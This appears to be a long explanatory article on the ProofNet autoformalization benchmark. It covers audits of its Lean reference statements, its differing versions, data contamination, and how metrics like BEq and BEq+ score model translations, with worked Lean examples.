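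| *Ground False* | 2026 | ProofNet, port not identified in the abstract | Lean checks, language-model judge, human review; faithfulness | 204 of 367 (56%) |

Poiroux estimated on 5 November 2024, in the thread where he proposed a corrected set, that more than 25% of the 371 pairs (at least 93) had errors. He had already spent some time fixing errors, but warned that he was not an expert in Lean or Mathlib and might have missed some or introduced new ones.

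The figure of 118 comes from a revision of the paper on type-checking by Poiroux and colleagues. The paper first appeared in 2024, but this revision cites software from January 2025. The final version, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, appeared at EMNLP 2025. In each of three rounds, the team read every reference statement, then ran the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and studied the proofs it found. Proofs that relied on a flaw in a statement exposed errors that the team had missed when reading. They also searched automatically for counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict each other. Their total is consistent with the earlier estimate, and the additional entries may have come from the later rounds.

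Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 82 findings, but this is not a count of wrong references, because most findings are only warnings and one statement can trigger several. Just 5 come with a certificate that Lean can check, and these are probably the 5 counterexamples. They caution against reading the totals as error rates.

One An, Marcus Min, Xujie Si and Osbert Bastani presented *Ground False* at an ICML workshop in 2026. Of the 367 references, 104 (28%) are false and another 100 (27%) are unfaithful but not false.

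### Which references did the *Ground False* team examine?

The abstract of *Ground False* refers only to "ProofNet formalizations", without identifying the port or explaining why there are 367 items instead of 371. If the team started from an uncorrected port, most of the 118 entries that Poiroux's group corrected should be among the 204. If they started from ProofNet#, the 204 would be errors that remained after the correction, and the total for the uncorrected references would be higher.

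An example in the paper by Feng and colleagues points to an uncorrected port. It is the reference that restricts Axler's vector space to complex scalars, which experts replaced in ProofNet-Verified. Feng and colleagues describe it as the one released with ProofNet, and Xujie Si worked on both papers, so the description is probably well informed. The code has Lean 4 names, such as `FiniteDimensional` where Lean 3 has `finite_dimensional`, so it cannot come directly from the original release. But the example is not conclusive, because ProofNet# kept the references in which Poiroux's group found no mistake, and this could be one of them.

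We also can't identify the port from the number 367. DeepSeek's port and ProofNet# both have 371 entries, so if the team started from one of these, they must have dropped or merged four. They might, for example, have removed duplicates or statements that no longer compile. The four entries hardly affect the result. The share of faulty entries would be 55.0% (204 of 371) if all four were sound and 56.1% (208 of 371) if all four were faulty.

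It probably also matters little which uncorrected port they used, because the ports Poiroux's group began with follow the Lean 3 text closely. Still, none of the four totals is known to come from checking the Lean 3 references themselves.

### How the search method affects the count

DeepSeek's port is one of the two that Poiroux and colleagues corrected, so they examined nearly the same text as Ammanamanchi and colleagues. Poiroux and colleagues found 118 faulty entries, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues could prove only 5 defects. Their counterexample checker looks for concrete values that disprove a theorem. This can work for a claim about natural numbers, but it is much harder for a claim about every metric space or group. If *Ground False* also used an uncorrected port, the checker found about one in twenty of the false references.

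People who read the statements miss errors too. The ProofNet# references for Axler's exercise 5.4 and Dummit and Foote's exercises 1.1.5 and 1.6.4 are still false. Poiroux's group either overlooked these errors or did not fully fix them. They count as errors under any standard, because a false statement cannot express a true exercise.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives an idea of how many errors a further search can find after human review. Researchers translated statements from 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had two language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for misformalizations in three passes, and checked the models' findings themselves. They found mistakes in 11 of the 50 cases, or 22%. Research theorems are harder to translate than undergraduate exercises, so this rate does not carry over to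 ProofNet. But it makes a large rise in reported errors between two audits of the same references less surprising, especially since the *Ground False* team used a language-model judge and the earlier auditors did not report using one.

If both teams worked from uncorrected ports, Poiroux's group found nothing wrong in at least 86 of the 204 references (204 minus 118). Some of these may contain errors that the group overlooked, and others may contain differences that it would not have called errors. The totals alone do not show how many there are of each.

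### Must a reference be equivalent to the exercise?

The 104 false references are the least disputable part of the total. They are open to dispute only where the English statement is itself false when read literally, as in Herstein's exercise 2.3.16, which is false for the group with one element. Whether the other 100 count as errors depends more on the standard used.

Much of the dispute is about missing hypotheses. Suppose an exercise has hypotheses A and H and conclusion G, and the reference omits H:

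- exercise: (A ∧ H) → G
- reference: A → G

If a reference omits a hypothesis but is still true, it generalizes the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise. This doesn't hold when the reference omits part of the conclusion, because that part stays unproved.

The *Fyan* team built this asymmetry into the system's grading. Each part of a Lean statement receives one of four grades:

- 3 if it has the same content and structure as the source;
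- 2 if it is equivalent once notation and definitions are unfolded;
- 1 if it is substantially different, but a short proof shows that the source's claim can still be recovered;
- 0 otherwise.

A statement's grade is the lowest grade of any of its parts. A harmless generalization gets a grade of 1, and by default the system sends it back for repair. Users can lower the threshold, but then the system has to prove in Lean that the altered statement implies a version closer to the source.

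The team also gives a general condition for recovering the source's claim. Write the exercise as "for all x in X, A₀(x) implies G₀(x)" and the candidate as "for all y in Y, A₁(y) implies G₁(y)". A proof of the candidate yields a proof of the exercise if we have:

- a map e from X to Y, so that each object in the exercise corresponds to one that the candidate covers;
- a proof that A₀(x) implies A₁(e(x)), so that the candidate's hypotheses hold for that object;
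- a proof that A₀(x) and G₁(e(x)) together imply G₀(x), so that the candidate's conclusion gives the one we want.

For an omitted hypothesis, all three are immediate because the map e leaves x unchanged, A₀ is A₁ with an extra condition, and the conclusions are the same. *Fyan* nevertheless says that "a recoverable change is still a semantic change".

There are good reasons to accept generalizations. Mathlib's contributors usually state theorems as generally as they can, so an experienced Lean user may leave out a hypothesis on purpose. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list it as a fault to state a theorem only for the real numbers when it holds in every ordered field. Taken literally, this would count against an exact translation of an exercise about real numbers. But they also treat a missing hypothesis as a fault, so a translator could be criticized either for following the text or for generalizing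 it.

The main objection is that a translation system has to reproduce the exercise. A system that omits a hypothesis has usually made a mistake, even if the result happens to be true. Consider the theorem that an injective linear map from a finite-dimensional space to itself is surjective. Without "finite-dimensional" it is false, because the map that takes (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) to (0, a₁, a₂, …) is injective but not surjective. To know that an omission is harmless, someone has to prove the more general statement. That statement may also be harder to prove than the exercise, which matters when researchers use the reference to test a proving system. A program that compares a model's answer with the reference may also reject an exact translation, because the more general statement does not follow from it.

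Poiroux and colleagues' standard is semantic equivalence, which excludes generalizations if applied strictly. The abstract of *Ground False* does not give the number of true generalizations among the 100. If there are any, a reader who accepts them would count fewer than 204 wrong references, but could not tell from the abstract how many fewer.

### Unstated conventions

Some exercises, such as Artin's about the ideal M, leave out an assumption, and auditors also have to decide whether the Lean should include it. In 7 of the 50 research papers in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, the printed theorem also leaves out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and is false without it.

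Whether the Lean is faithful sometimes depends on an earlier chapter, as with Axler's convention about real and complex scalars. Feng and colleagues tested how well a language model judges faithfulness with and without such context. They took the 85 pairs that their annotators had found undecidable and gave each pair two contexts, one that made the Lean faithful and one that made it unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged both versions correctly for 96.9% of the pairs. Without any context, the correct answer was "undecidable", but the model gave it only 28.2% of the time. It called the Lean unfaithful in 46.3% of cases and faithful in 25.5%.

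A ProofNet entry contains the exercise but not the chapter around it. A language-model judge that sees only the entry may therefore assume a convention of its own, and in this test the model's guesses leaned towards "unfaithful". The same could have happened with the judge in *Ground False*, although human reviewers may have corrected its verdicts. It is unclear from the abstract how much of the textbooks the judge or the reviewers could consult.

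### How often do annotators agree?

The *Ground False* abstract calls judgments of faithfulness "inherently subjective" but gives no rate of agreement. Poiroux and colleagues judged each model translation twice to reduce mistakes but do not report how often the two judgments differed.

Feng and colleagues measured how much their annotations changed under review. Four graduate-level experts linked phrases in the English to phrases in the Lean and labeled each link as faithful or unfaithful. A second annotator then reviewed and revised every item. The final links overlapped with the first version by 81.9%, with labels taken into account. This is not a rate of independent agreement, because the second annotator edited the first one's work instead of starting afresh. The overlap also falls when the two annotators agree on the verdict but select different stretches of text.

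The relabeling by the *Fyan* team shows more directly how much a stricter standard can raise an error count. Experts had labeled 150 of the 300 statements consistent with their sources, and the relabeling changed 56 of those, or 37%. In ProofNet, Poiroux's group found no mistake in 253 entries. If 37% of those failed a stricter reading, there would be about 94 more errors, slightly more than the gap of 86 between 118 and 204. The comparison is rough because the statements come from a different collection, but it suggests that a stricter standard could produce a gap of this size without a better search for errors. It cannot explain the whole gap if some of the references that Poiroux's group passed are false.

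### Axler's exercise 3.8

The reference for Axler's exercise 3.8, which auditors have criticized, shows why it matters whether a theorem remains true without a hypothesis. The exercise is to prove that, for a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to a vector space W, V has a subspace U such that U ∩ null T = {0} and range T = {Tu : u ∈ U}. Here null T, the null space of T, is the set of vectors that T sends to 0, and range T is the set of all values Tv.

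The ProofNet reference omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional, but the theorem is true for every vector space. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless use the omission as their first example of a missing hypothesis. They call the condition essential and say that complements might not exist without it, so the conclusion "need not hold".

Two subspaces N and U of V are complements if N ∩ U = {0} and every vector in V is the sum of a vector in N and a vector in U. Let U be a complement of null T. Then U ∩ null T = {0} by definition. Now take any vector Tv in the range of T, and write v = n + u with n in null T and u in U. Since Tn = 0,

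Tv = Tn + Tu = Tu.

So every value of T is the value of T at some vector in U. Conversely, every Tu is in the range of T because U is contained in V. This proves the theorem without using the dimension of V.

We still need to know that null T has a complement. To construct one, take a basis of null T, extend it to a basis of V, and let U be the subspace spanned by the added vectors. In a finite-dimensional space, we can add these vectors one at a time until we have a basis. In general the extension requires the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely. Mathlib contains the result as a theorem:

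```lean
theorem Submodule.exists_isCompl (p : Submodule K V) :
    ∃ q : Submodule K V, IsCompl p q
```

`K` is a field (or a division ring, where multiplication need not be commutative), and `V` is a vector space over `K`. For a vector space, `Submodule` means subspace, and `IsCompl p q` means that `p` and `q` are complements. The theorem has no hypothesis about the dimension of `V`.

The exercise does need the scalars to form a field. If they were integers, T could take each integer to its remainder modulo 2, and its null space would be the even numbers. Any U containing a nonzero integer k would also contain 2k, which is even and nonzero, so only U = {0} would meet the null space in {0} alone. But T takes 0 to 0, so the image of that U would miss the remainder 1. The ProofNet reference excludes this case because it requires a field.

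Ammanamanchi and colleagues are right that the Lean differs from the English. The reference is unfaithful if it has to be equivalent to the text, but an auditor who accepts true generalizations would pass it. The Lean statement is true without the missing hypothesis, so adding it would only bring the statement closer to Axler's. It is understandable to think the hypothesis is necessary, because Axler proves the existence of complements only for finite-dimensional spaces, and a student who relies on his book does need it.

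Auditors can avoid this kind of mistake by proving either the reference or its negation in Lean. For exercise 3.8, a short proof from `Submodule.exists_isCompl` would have shown that the omission is harmless. An auditor's claim that a reference is false is more credible with a Lean proof of the negation. Lean cannot check whether a true reference is faithful, so error counts that include true but unfaithful references will still depend on the auditors' standard for faithfulness.

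## What did the corrected releases change, and what is still wrong in them?

ProofNet exists in at least five versions: the Lean 3 original, two early Lean 4 ports, and two corrected releases, ProofNet# and ProofNet-Verified. Someone who downloads "ProofNet" may get any of them, and the Lean statement for the same exercise can differ between versions.

| Version | Date | Maintainer | Lean version | References corrected | Method |
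|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | February 2023 | Azerbayev and colleagues | Lean 3 | "A few errors" after release | Not described |
| First port | March 2024 | Vishwakarma and Chakraborty | Lean 4, up to 4.20.0 | Few or none at first | Translation by hand |
| DeepSeek's port | August 2024 | DeepSeek | Lean 4 | Few or none | Near-direct translation |
| ProofNet# | Early 2025 | Poiroux and colleagues | 4.7.0 to 4.16.0-rc2 | 118 faulty entries of 371 | Three rounds of reading, proof search and counterexample search |
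| ProofNet-Verified | 2026 | An, Min, Si and Bastani | Lean 4 | 204 of 367 judged unfaithful | Lean checks, language-model judge, human review |

### The early Lean 4 ports

Lean 4 had its first stable release in September 2023, about half a year after ProofNet came out. It cannot read Lean 3 files, so using ProofNet with Lean 4 required rewriting its statements. Vishwakarma and Abhijit Chakraborty did this by hand to test their own theorem prover. DeepSeek distributed another port with its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

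An accurate port can still keep the original's mistakes. In Herstein's exercise on groups of order 5, for example, the faulty Lean 3 conclusion `comm_group G` becomes `CommGroup G` in Lean 4, which has the same fault. To correct it, the person making the port would have to go back to the English exercise, which isn't necessary just to make the file compile.

The first port is still in use. Its package page, *ProofNet-lean4*, under Vishwakarma's account, rahul3613, dates the last update to 28 September 2025 and lists a successful build with Lean 4.20.0, but doesn't indicate whether any of the updates corrected a statement. The stated compatibility of ProofNet# ends at a test release of Lean 4.16.0, so a researcher who chooses whichever version works with a newer Lean could end up with the uncorrected statements.

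### How Poiroux's group made ProofNet#

When Poiroux announced his corrections in November 2024, he planned to call the new set "ProofNet 1.1". He preferred to avoid having several variants of a benchmark, but he wanted a distinct name so that nobody would compare scores on the new references with scores on the old ones. He put the old and new statements on a website and asked for criticism. People replied in the thread about training data and about miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems with similar faults, but nobody discussed an individual correction.

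Poiroux and colleagues therefore relied on their own three rounds of reading, proof search and counterexample search. They looked for counterexamples with `plausible`, a Lean tool that tries sample values for the variables and reports any that make the statement false. They checked for contradictory hypotheses by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, a method adapted from DeepSeek's first prover. Repeating the cycle after repairs gave them a chance to catch errors that other errors had hidden, as in Rudin's exercise 5.3.

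### Why only the references changed

ProofNet# leaves the informal statements unchanged. Poiroux and colleagues did this so that published results that don't depend on the reference formalizations, such as human evaluations and type-check rates, would still hold.

This is right for human evaluation, as long as the judges compare each translation with the English. Type-check rates also depend on the versions of Lean and Mathlib, so the 2023 rates, from Lean 3, are not directly comparable with Lean 4 rates on any version of ProofNet. Scores for proving are different, because the reference is itself the problem the system has to solve.

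Some of the English statements still contain mistakes. In Artin's exercise about the ideal M, ProofNet# adds to the formal statement the hypothesis that some element lies outside M, but the English still omits it. A word-for-word translation of the English is therefore false while the reference is true, so a program that compares them should find that they are not equivalent. This is fair only if a translation system ought to supply the conditions that a mathematician would take for granted.

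The informal proofs are unchanged too. The ProofNet# dataset card proposes a task in which a system receives a Lean statement and an informal proof and has to write the proof in Lean. The exercise on groups of order 312 still has the informal proof for groups of order 351, so a system that follows it will fail, even though the Lean statement is now correct.

The dataset also has a separate field for the header, which contains the imports and namespaces that a statement needs. A namespace is a prefix that Lean lets users omit once they have opened it. The corrected reference for groups of order 312 uses the shortened name `card G`, which Lean can interpret only after the header has opened the right namespace. Copying the statement without its header may cause an error, or give a different definition if the user's own file has opened another namespace.

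The dataset card has no changelog, although it links to a comparison with the earlier ports. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, shows an update on 6 February 2025 but not which entries it affected, if any. Researchers need to give the revision as well as the dataset's name to identify the exact text they used.

### Known errors in ProofNet#

At least four references in ProofNet# are wrong. Those for Axler's exercise 5.4 and for Dummit and Foote's exercises 1.1.5 and 1.6.4 are false. The reference for Dummit and Foote's exercise 4.3.26 is true but much too weak.

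The three false statements show a gap in the automatic checks. A prover can't prove a false statement, but it also fails on many true exercises that are too hard for it, so a failed search is weak evidence that a statement is false. `plausible` can't generate suitable test cases for a claim about every vector space, or about whether two infinite groups are isomorphic, so only a careful reader can catch errors in such statements.

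*Ground False* implies that many more errors remain. It found 204 entries unfaithful. Even if it audited an uncorrected port, and those 204 include all 118 entries that Poiroux's group repaired, the other 86 (23% of ProofNet#) are still unfaithful by its standard. This assumes that the group's compatibility edits did not happen to repair any of the 86.

### What the automatic warnings mean

The checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on ProofNet# gave one proved counterexample and 66 warnings. The counterexample could be one of the five from DeepSeek's port, or it could result from a new mistake made during the corrections.

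A warning means only that a few of Lean's automatic proof methods failed to establish a safety condition, such as a nonzero denominator. Consider two invented statements:

```lean
theorem ratio_le (x : ℝ) : x / x ≤ 1
theorem ratio_eq (x : ℝ) : x / x = 1
```

Both statements omit the hypothesis that x is nonzero, so both deserve a warning, but only the second is false. When x = 0, Lean computes 0/0 = 0, which satisfies the first statement's bound of at most 1 but not the second's claim of equality with 1.

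The checker also warns about some divisions that are safe. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of dividing by a variable of type `{x : ℝ // 0 < x}`, the positive real numbers. The type guarantees that the variable is not zero, but the checker can miss this because it looks for a separate hypothesis.

Of the 67 findings, 30 involve possible division by zero, truncated subtraction, integer division, functions applied outside their domain, or the counterexample. The other 37 belong to smaller categories, which probably include variables that a statement introduces but never uses. An unused variable sometimes means that a condition is missing, as in Rudin's exercise 2.27, but it can also be harmless.

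### ProofNet-Verified

An, Min, Si and Bastani released ProofNet-Verified on GitHub, together with the code for their audit. *Ground False* presents it as the corrected benchmark. If the team kept every reference that passed the audit and replaced the rest, 163 are unchanged and 204 are new. The abstract does not confirm these numbers.

The abstract does not mention ProofNet# either, so it is unclear whether the team built on the earlier repairs or made its own. If it worked independently, the two releases may correct the same exercise in different ways. Rudin's exercise 3.21, for example, needs the condition that each set contains the next. One release could state this for consecutive sets and the other for any two sets in the sequence. The two statements are equivalent, but a program that compares a model's answer with the reference might accept the answer under one version and reject it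 under the other.

One reference known to have been replaced is the Axler formalization that allowed only complex scalars. The new version follows the convention in Axler's book, but a system that sees only the exercise has to guess that convention or recall it from training.

ProofNet-Verified probably contains errors too. Poiroux's group checked its own references three times and still left several false ones. *Ground False* had the advantage of a language-model judge, which can compare the Lean with the English, but both the judge and the human reviewers can be wrong. Their verdicts also reflect one team's view of faithfulness.

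### Which version did a paper use?

Having several versions of ProofNet makes results harder to compare. If one group tests its prover on DeepSeek's port and another uses ProofNet#, up to 118 of the theorems may differ. In the exercise on groups of order 312, for example, only the prover tested on DeepSeek's port can use p = 5. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested had lower pass rates on ProofNet#. A prover could therefore appear to get worse between two papers only because the second paper used better references.

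Corrections to one version of a benchmark also fail to reach others. Rute (2025) complained that without better standards, benchmarks split into versions, some fixed and others not, and called miniF2F one of the worst cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on six nearly complete versions of miniF2F and got 74 to 193 findings per version. They add that researchers often don't specify in their papers which version they used.

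Recent papers on ProofNet differ in how clearly they identify their version:

- **Poiroux and colleagues** use ProofNet# but sometimes call it ProofNet. Their abstract, for instance, reports a gain of up to 18.4 percentage points "on ProofNet". This matches the result for a model called Llemma 7B, which rose from 10.9% to 29.3% in a table headed ProofNet#. People judged those translations against the English, so the name makes no difference to the number. The same table has scores from an automatic comparison with the references, where it does matter.
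- **Ammanamanchi and colleagues** link to the source of both versions that they checked, but without a revision number for either. They call DeepSeek's port "original" in their table of findings, and elsewhere print a Lean 3 statement as ProofNet's.
- **The abstract of *Ground False*** does not identify its version.
- **Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization***, name ProofNet# but describe it as a set of 185 theorems. This is the size of the validation part, so they probably used only that part.

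Feng, Lou and Sharma reworded each exercise slightly, had a model translate both wordings, and compared the two translations with each other, so their main result depends less on the version of the references than on the version of Mathlib. On ProofNet#, between 34% and 50% of the compilation failures occurred because the model used a name that Mathlib doesn't have, such as `SimpleGroup` for `IsSimpleGroup`. Mathlib's contributors sometimes rename definitions, so the same translation may compile with one release and fail with another.

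Similar names add to the confusion. Poiroux and colleagues released ProofNetVerif alongside ProofNet#. It is a collection of model translations, each labeled correct or incorrect, and not an earlier form of ProofNet-Verified. *ProofNet++* (2025) describes a system that repairs its own failed proofs, and also uses the name for its own benchmark.

### Have models already seen the answers?

In 2024, Poiroux wanted to publish the corrected set only on Hugging Face. He hoped this would keep the new references out of training data, which he thought companies collected more often from GitHub. A model that has memorized the references can reproduce them without being able to translate, a problem known as data contamination. Rute replied that datasets on Hugging Face are "prime training material". He recommended canary strings, unusual strings of characters that developers can search for to exclude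 a file from training. But he suspected it was too late to protect ProofNet, even in a corrected version.

Poiroux accepted that it might be too late for theorem proving but not for translation. Researchers still judged translations by hand, and metrics that compared them with references were only just appearing. He argued that such metrics need accurate references, or they may favour models that make the same mistakes as people.

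Another user, Alex Meiburg, tested ChatGPT with the beginning of Rudin's exercise 1.16(a), in which x and y are points a distance d apart in a space of at least three dimensions and r is a positive number. His prompt ended with "Prove that if 2r > d,". ChatGPT continued that there is a point z at distance r from both x and y. Meiburg first thought this matched the dataset exactly, then noticed that the exercise asks for infinitely many such points. He still considered it memorization, because his prompt had not mentioned z. Rute wondered if ChatGPT had searched the web, but Meiburg thought not, since the answer came quickly and without links.

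This is weak evidence. The condition 2r > d is a strong hint, because it guarantees that the spheres of radius r around x and y meet, and z is the obvious name for a third point. An exact copy would also have included "infinitely many". Poiroux objected instead that the exercises come from well-known textbooks, so a model may have been trained on the English but not on ProofNet. For translation, the important question is whether it was trained on the Lean.

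Poiroux and colleagues later examined the models in their own study and concluded that contamination was unlikely. They give October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data and March 2023 for Meta's Llama 3 8B, both before the first Lean 4 port appeared in March 2024. This partly supports their conclusion, but the Lean 3 references had been public since February 2023, so GPT-4o in particular could have learned from those. The developers of Llemma explicitly excluded ProofNet from their mathematical training text.

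Some specialized models have been exposed to ProofNet. Poiroux and colleagues report that the model used to create Lean Workbook, a set of about 57,000 synthetic translations, was trained on ProofNet and miniF2F. Models trained on Lean Workbook may therefore have learned from ProofNet indirectly, so the group did not test them on it. Feng, Lou and Sharma report that the training data of two more models, Kimina and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, overlap with ProofNet.

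Corrected references reduce the benefit of memorization, but only where they differ from the old ones. A model that repeats the uncorrected references should fail a comparison with ProofNet# on the 118 faulty entries, but will still pass on the other 253.

Poiroux and colleagues also built a benchmark, RLM25, from material that appeared after the models' training data ended. It contains 619 theorems from six Lean research projects that became public between October 2023 and March 2024. This protects against contamination only for models trained on older data.

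## How is a model's translation scored against a reference?

A correct translation rarely matches the reference word for word, so researchers need another way to judge correctness. Reference-free metrics test the translation alone or compare it with the English exercise. Reference-based metrics compare it with the Lean statement in the benchmark.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Test |
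|---|---|---|
| Type-check rate | Nothing | Lean accepts the statement as well formed |
| Human judgment | The English | An expert reads both |
| Language-model judge | Usually the English | A model reads both |
| BLEU | The reference | The two texts share many sequences of words |
| BEq, BEq_L, BEq+ | The reference | Restricted proofs derive each statement from the other |

### Type-check rate, human judgment and BLEU

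Every correct translation type-checks, so the type-check rate is an upper limit on accuracy, but it is a poor guide to which of two systems is more accurate. Poiroux and colleagues selected one of 50 translations per exercise after discarding those that failed to type-check. Llemma 34B produced a translation that type-checked for 89.6% of the exercises in the validation half of ProofNet# and a correct one for 29.5%. GPT-4o produced fewer translations that type-checked (65.6%) but more that were correct (44.8%). The group suggests using type-check rates only to compare different settings of a single model.

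Poiroux and colleagues consider human judgment the most reliable way to score a translation. But an expert has to read every translation, and in some experiments they generated 1,000 per exercise.

BLEU comes from machine translation research and measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. It suits Lean badly because changing a single symbol, such as `0 < n` to `0 ≤ n`, can make a theorem false, while renaming all the variables changes much of the text without affecting the meaning. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), experts compared 200 model translations with their ProofNet references and judged 70 of the pairs equivalent. With the best possible cut-off, BLEU matched the experts' judgments on 68.5% of the pairs, compared with 65% for a program that rejected every pair. Several early papers reported BLEU, although Azerbayev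 and colleagues had already found that it correlated poorly with accuracy.

### Why logical equivalence is too weak a test

It might seem enough to ask Lean for a proof that the translation and the reference imply each other. But any two provable statements do. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of the statements that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational:

```lean
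example (h : Nat.Prime 5) : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  irrational_sqrt_two
example (h : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)) : Nat.Prime 5 := by
  norm_num
```

Both proofs ignore the hypothesis `h` and prove the conclusion directly. Two false statements also imply each other, because anything follows from a false hypothesis. With an unlimited prover, the test would therefore compare only truth values, and any true theorem would pass as a translation of any true exercise.

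The problem grows as provers improve. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to prove both directions of the equivalence for 104 pairs they had judged non-equivalent. It succeeded for 45 pairs when the prompt did not restrict the proof, and for 43 when the prompt encouraged shortcuts.

Lean also has a much stricter notion of equivalence called definitional equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become identical when Lean unfolds definitions and computes. For a natural number n, `n + 0` is definitionally equal to `n`, but `0 + n` is not, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. In the test by Liu and colleagues, checking for definitional equality identified only 8 of the 70 equivalent pairs.

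### How BEq works

Liu and colleagues designed BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence) to lie between these extremes. It looks for a proof that gets from one statement to the other in a few simple steps. Lean users write proofs with tactics, commands that each carry out a step, and BEq limits which tactics the proof may use. To derive statement P from statement Q, it proceeds as follows:

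1. It adds Q to the Lean file as a theorem that ends in `sorry`, so that a proof of P can use it.
2. It tries to prove P with `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library and the hypotheses for a theorem that finishes the proof.
3. If that fails, a language model called InternLM-Math-Plus-20B writes several candidate proofs (16 in the test on 200 pairs). They may contain only `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`.
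4. The derivation succeeds if Lean accepts a proof that uses Q.

BEq then swaps P and Q and repeats the procedure. It counts the statements as equivalent only if both derivations succeed. The list of tactics omits powerful automatic ones such as `simp` and `omega`, which can prove many statements without using Q.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with an exercise about groups of even order. The task is to show that such a group has an element other than the identity that is its own inverse. One formalization writes "even" as `Even`, and the other says that the order leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. The second follows from the first like this:

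```lean
variable {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]

theorem sQ (hQ : Even (Fintype.card G)) :
    ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  sorry

theorem sP (hP : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  have hEven : Even (Fintype.card G) := by exact?
  exact sQ hEven
```

The first line introduces the finite group `G` for both theorems. The `have` line converts the remainder condition into `Even`, and the last line applies `sQ`. The proof contains no group theory, since `sQ` supplies the element. The proof in the other direction converts `Even` back into a remainder and applies `sP`, so the pair passes.

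### How BEq+ works

Poiroux and colleagues removed the language model, which needs a graphics processor. Their first metric, BEq_L, runs only `exact?` in each direction and accepts a proof only if it uses the other statement. It would probably miss the pair about even order, because `exact?` can use the hypotheses of `sP` to satisfy those of `sQ` only as they are written.

BEq+ starts with the same check and then tries fixed strategies:

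- **Matching the conclusions.** The tactic `apply` matches the conclusion of P with that of Q, and leaves Q's hypotheses to prove. If the conclusions differ slightly, `convert` matches what it can and leaves the differences to prove as well. BEq+ runs `convert` at six depths of matching.
- **Going through the other conclusion.** BEq+ uses `have` to introduce Q's conclusion as an intermediate claim, proves it from Q with `apply_rules`, and then tries to derive P from it.

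BEq+ tries to prove whatever remains with `exact?` and a few automatic tactics: `tauto` for propositional logic, `simp_all_arith!` for simplification and linear arithmetic, and `noncomm_ring` for identities in rings. In the example above, `apply sQ` leaves the goal `Even (Fintype.card G)`. `exact?` can prove this with Mathlib's `Nat.even_iff`, which says a number is even exactly when its remainder modulo 2 is 0. The same theorem works in the other direction, so BEq+ should accept the pair without a language model.

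### A correct translation that fails

Suppose an invented exercise asks for a proof that 16 divides n⁴ − 1 for every odd integer n. The reference has a hypothesis that n is odd, while the model writes the odd number as 2k + 1:

```lean
theorem ref (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : 16 ∣ n ^ 4 - 1 := by
  sorry
theorem cand (k : ℤ) : 16 ∣ (2 * k + 1) ^ 4 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

A mathematician would consider these the same theorem. The translation follows easily from the reference, because `apply ref` sets n to 2k + 1 and leaves only the goal that 2k + 1 is odd.

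In the other direction, the hypothesis `hn` guarantees that some k satisfies n = 2k + 1, but the proof has to extract that k before it can use `cand`. `apply cand` fails because the variable `n` does not have the form `2 * k + 1`. The `have` strategy fails because the reference contains no k with which to state the intermediate claim. `convert` can at best reduce the problem to finding k, which the finishing tactics are not designed to do. BEq+ should therefore reject the pair.

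Three of the tactics that BEq allows are enough for a proof:

```lean
  cases' hn with k hk
  rw [hk]
  exact cand k
```

The first line extracts k and the equation n = 2k + 1, and the second replaces n with 2k + 1. BEq accepts the pair if its language model happens to write similar lines. If either metric rejects a pair, its search found no suitable proof, but the statements may still be equivalent.

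### Incorrect translations that pass

BEq and BEq+ still allow library theorems, so a tactic can sometimes prove the reference without real help from the translation. Poiroux and colleagues report such a case. The exercise concerns Gaussian integers, the numbers x + yi where x and y are integers. It asks for a proof that if an integer a divides an integer b among the Gaussian integers, then a also divides b among the ordinary integers. The model's translation assumes what it should prove:

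```lean
-- reference
(a b : ℤ) : (ofInt a : GaussianInt) ∣ ofInt b → a ∣ b
-- translation
(a b : ℤ) (ha : a ∣ b) : a ∣ b
```

BEq+ derives the reference by applying the translation. The conclusions match, which leaves the hypothesis `a ∣ b` to prove. Proving `a ∣ b` is the whole exercise, but the simplifier can do it from facts in Mathlib. Deriving the translation from the reference is trivial because the translation's conclusion is also its hypothesis. BEq+ therefore accepts the translation even though it has no content.

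BEq+ is most likely to accept a wrong translation when the exercise is easy. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research mathematics, notes that a theorem Lean's automation can prove follows from any statement. If a model translates only a special case of such a theorem, BEq+ can still prove the full version.

Li and colleagues tested this weakness on 100 non-equivalent pairs, and BEq+ accepted 54 as equivalent. Half of the pairs came from real model translations, including all 10 that BEq+ was known to accept wrongly in the test data. The researchers built the other half from statements that are easy to prove. In 18 of these, one statement is the other plus an extra claim, and BEq+ accepted all 18. It also accepted 13 of the 14 pairs that combined a statement with an unrelated true fact. The set was designed to provoke errors, so 54% is not an estimate of how often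 BEq+ is wrong in practice. Poiroux's group has since found related errors and changed the default settings to prevent them.

### How well do BEq and BEq+ agree with people?

In the test on 200 pairs, BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130. Its precision (the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent) was 100%, and its recall (the share of equivalent pairs that it accepted) was 72.9%. `exact?` alone accepted 47, so the language model added only four.

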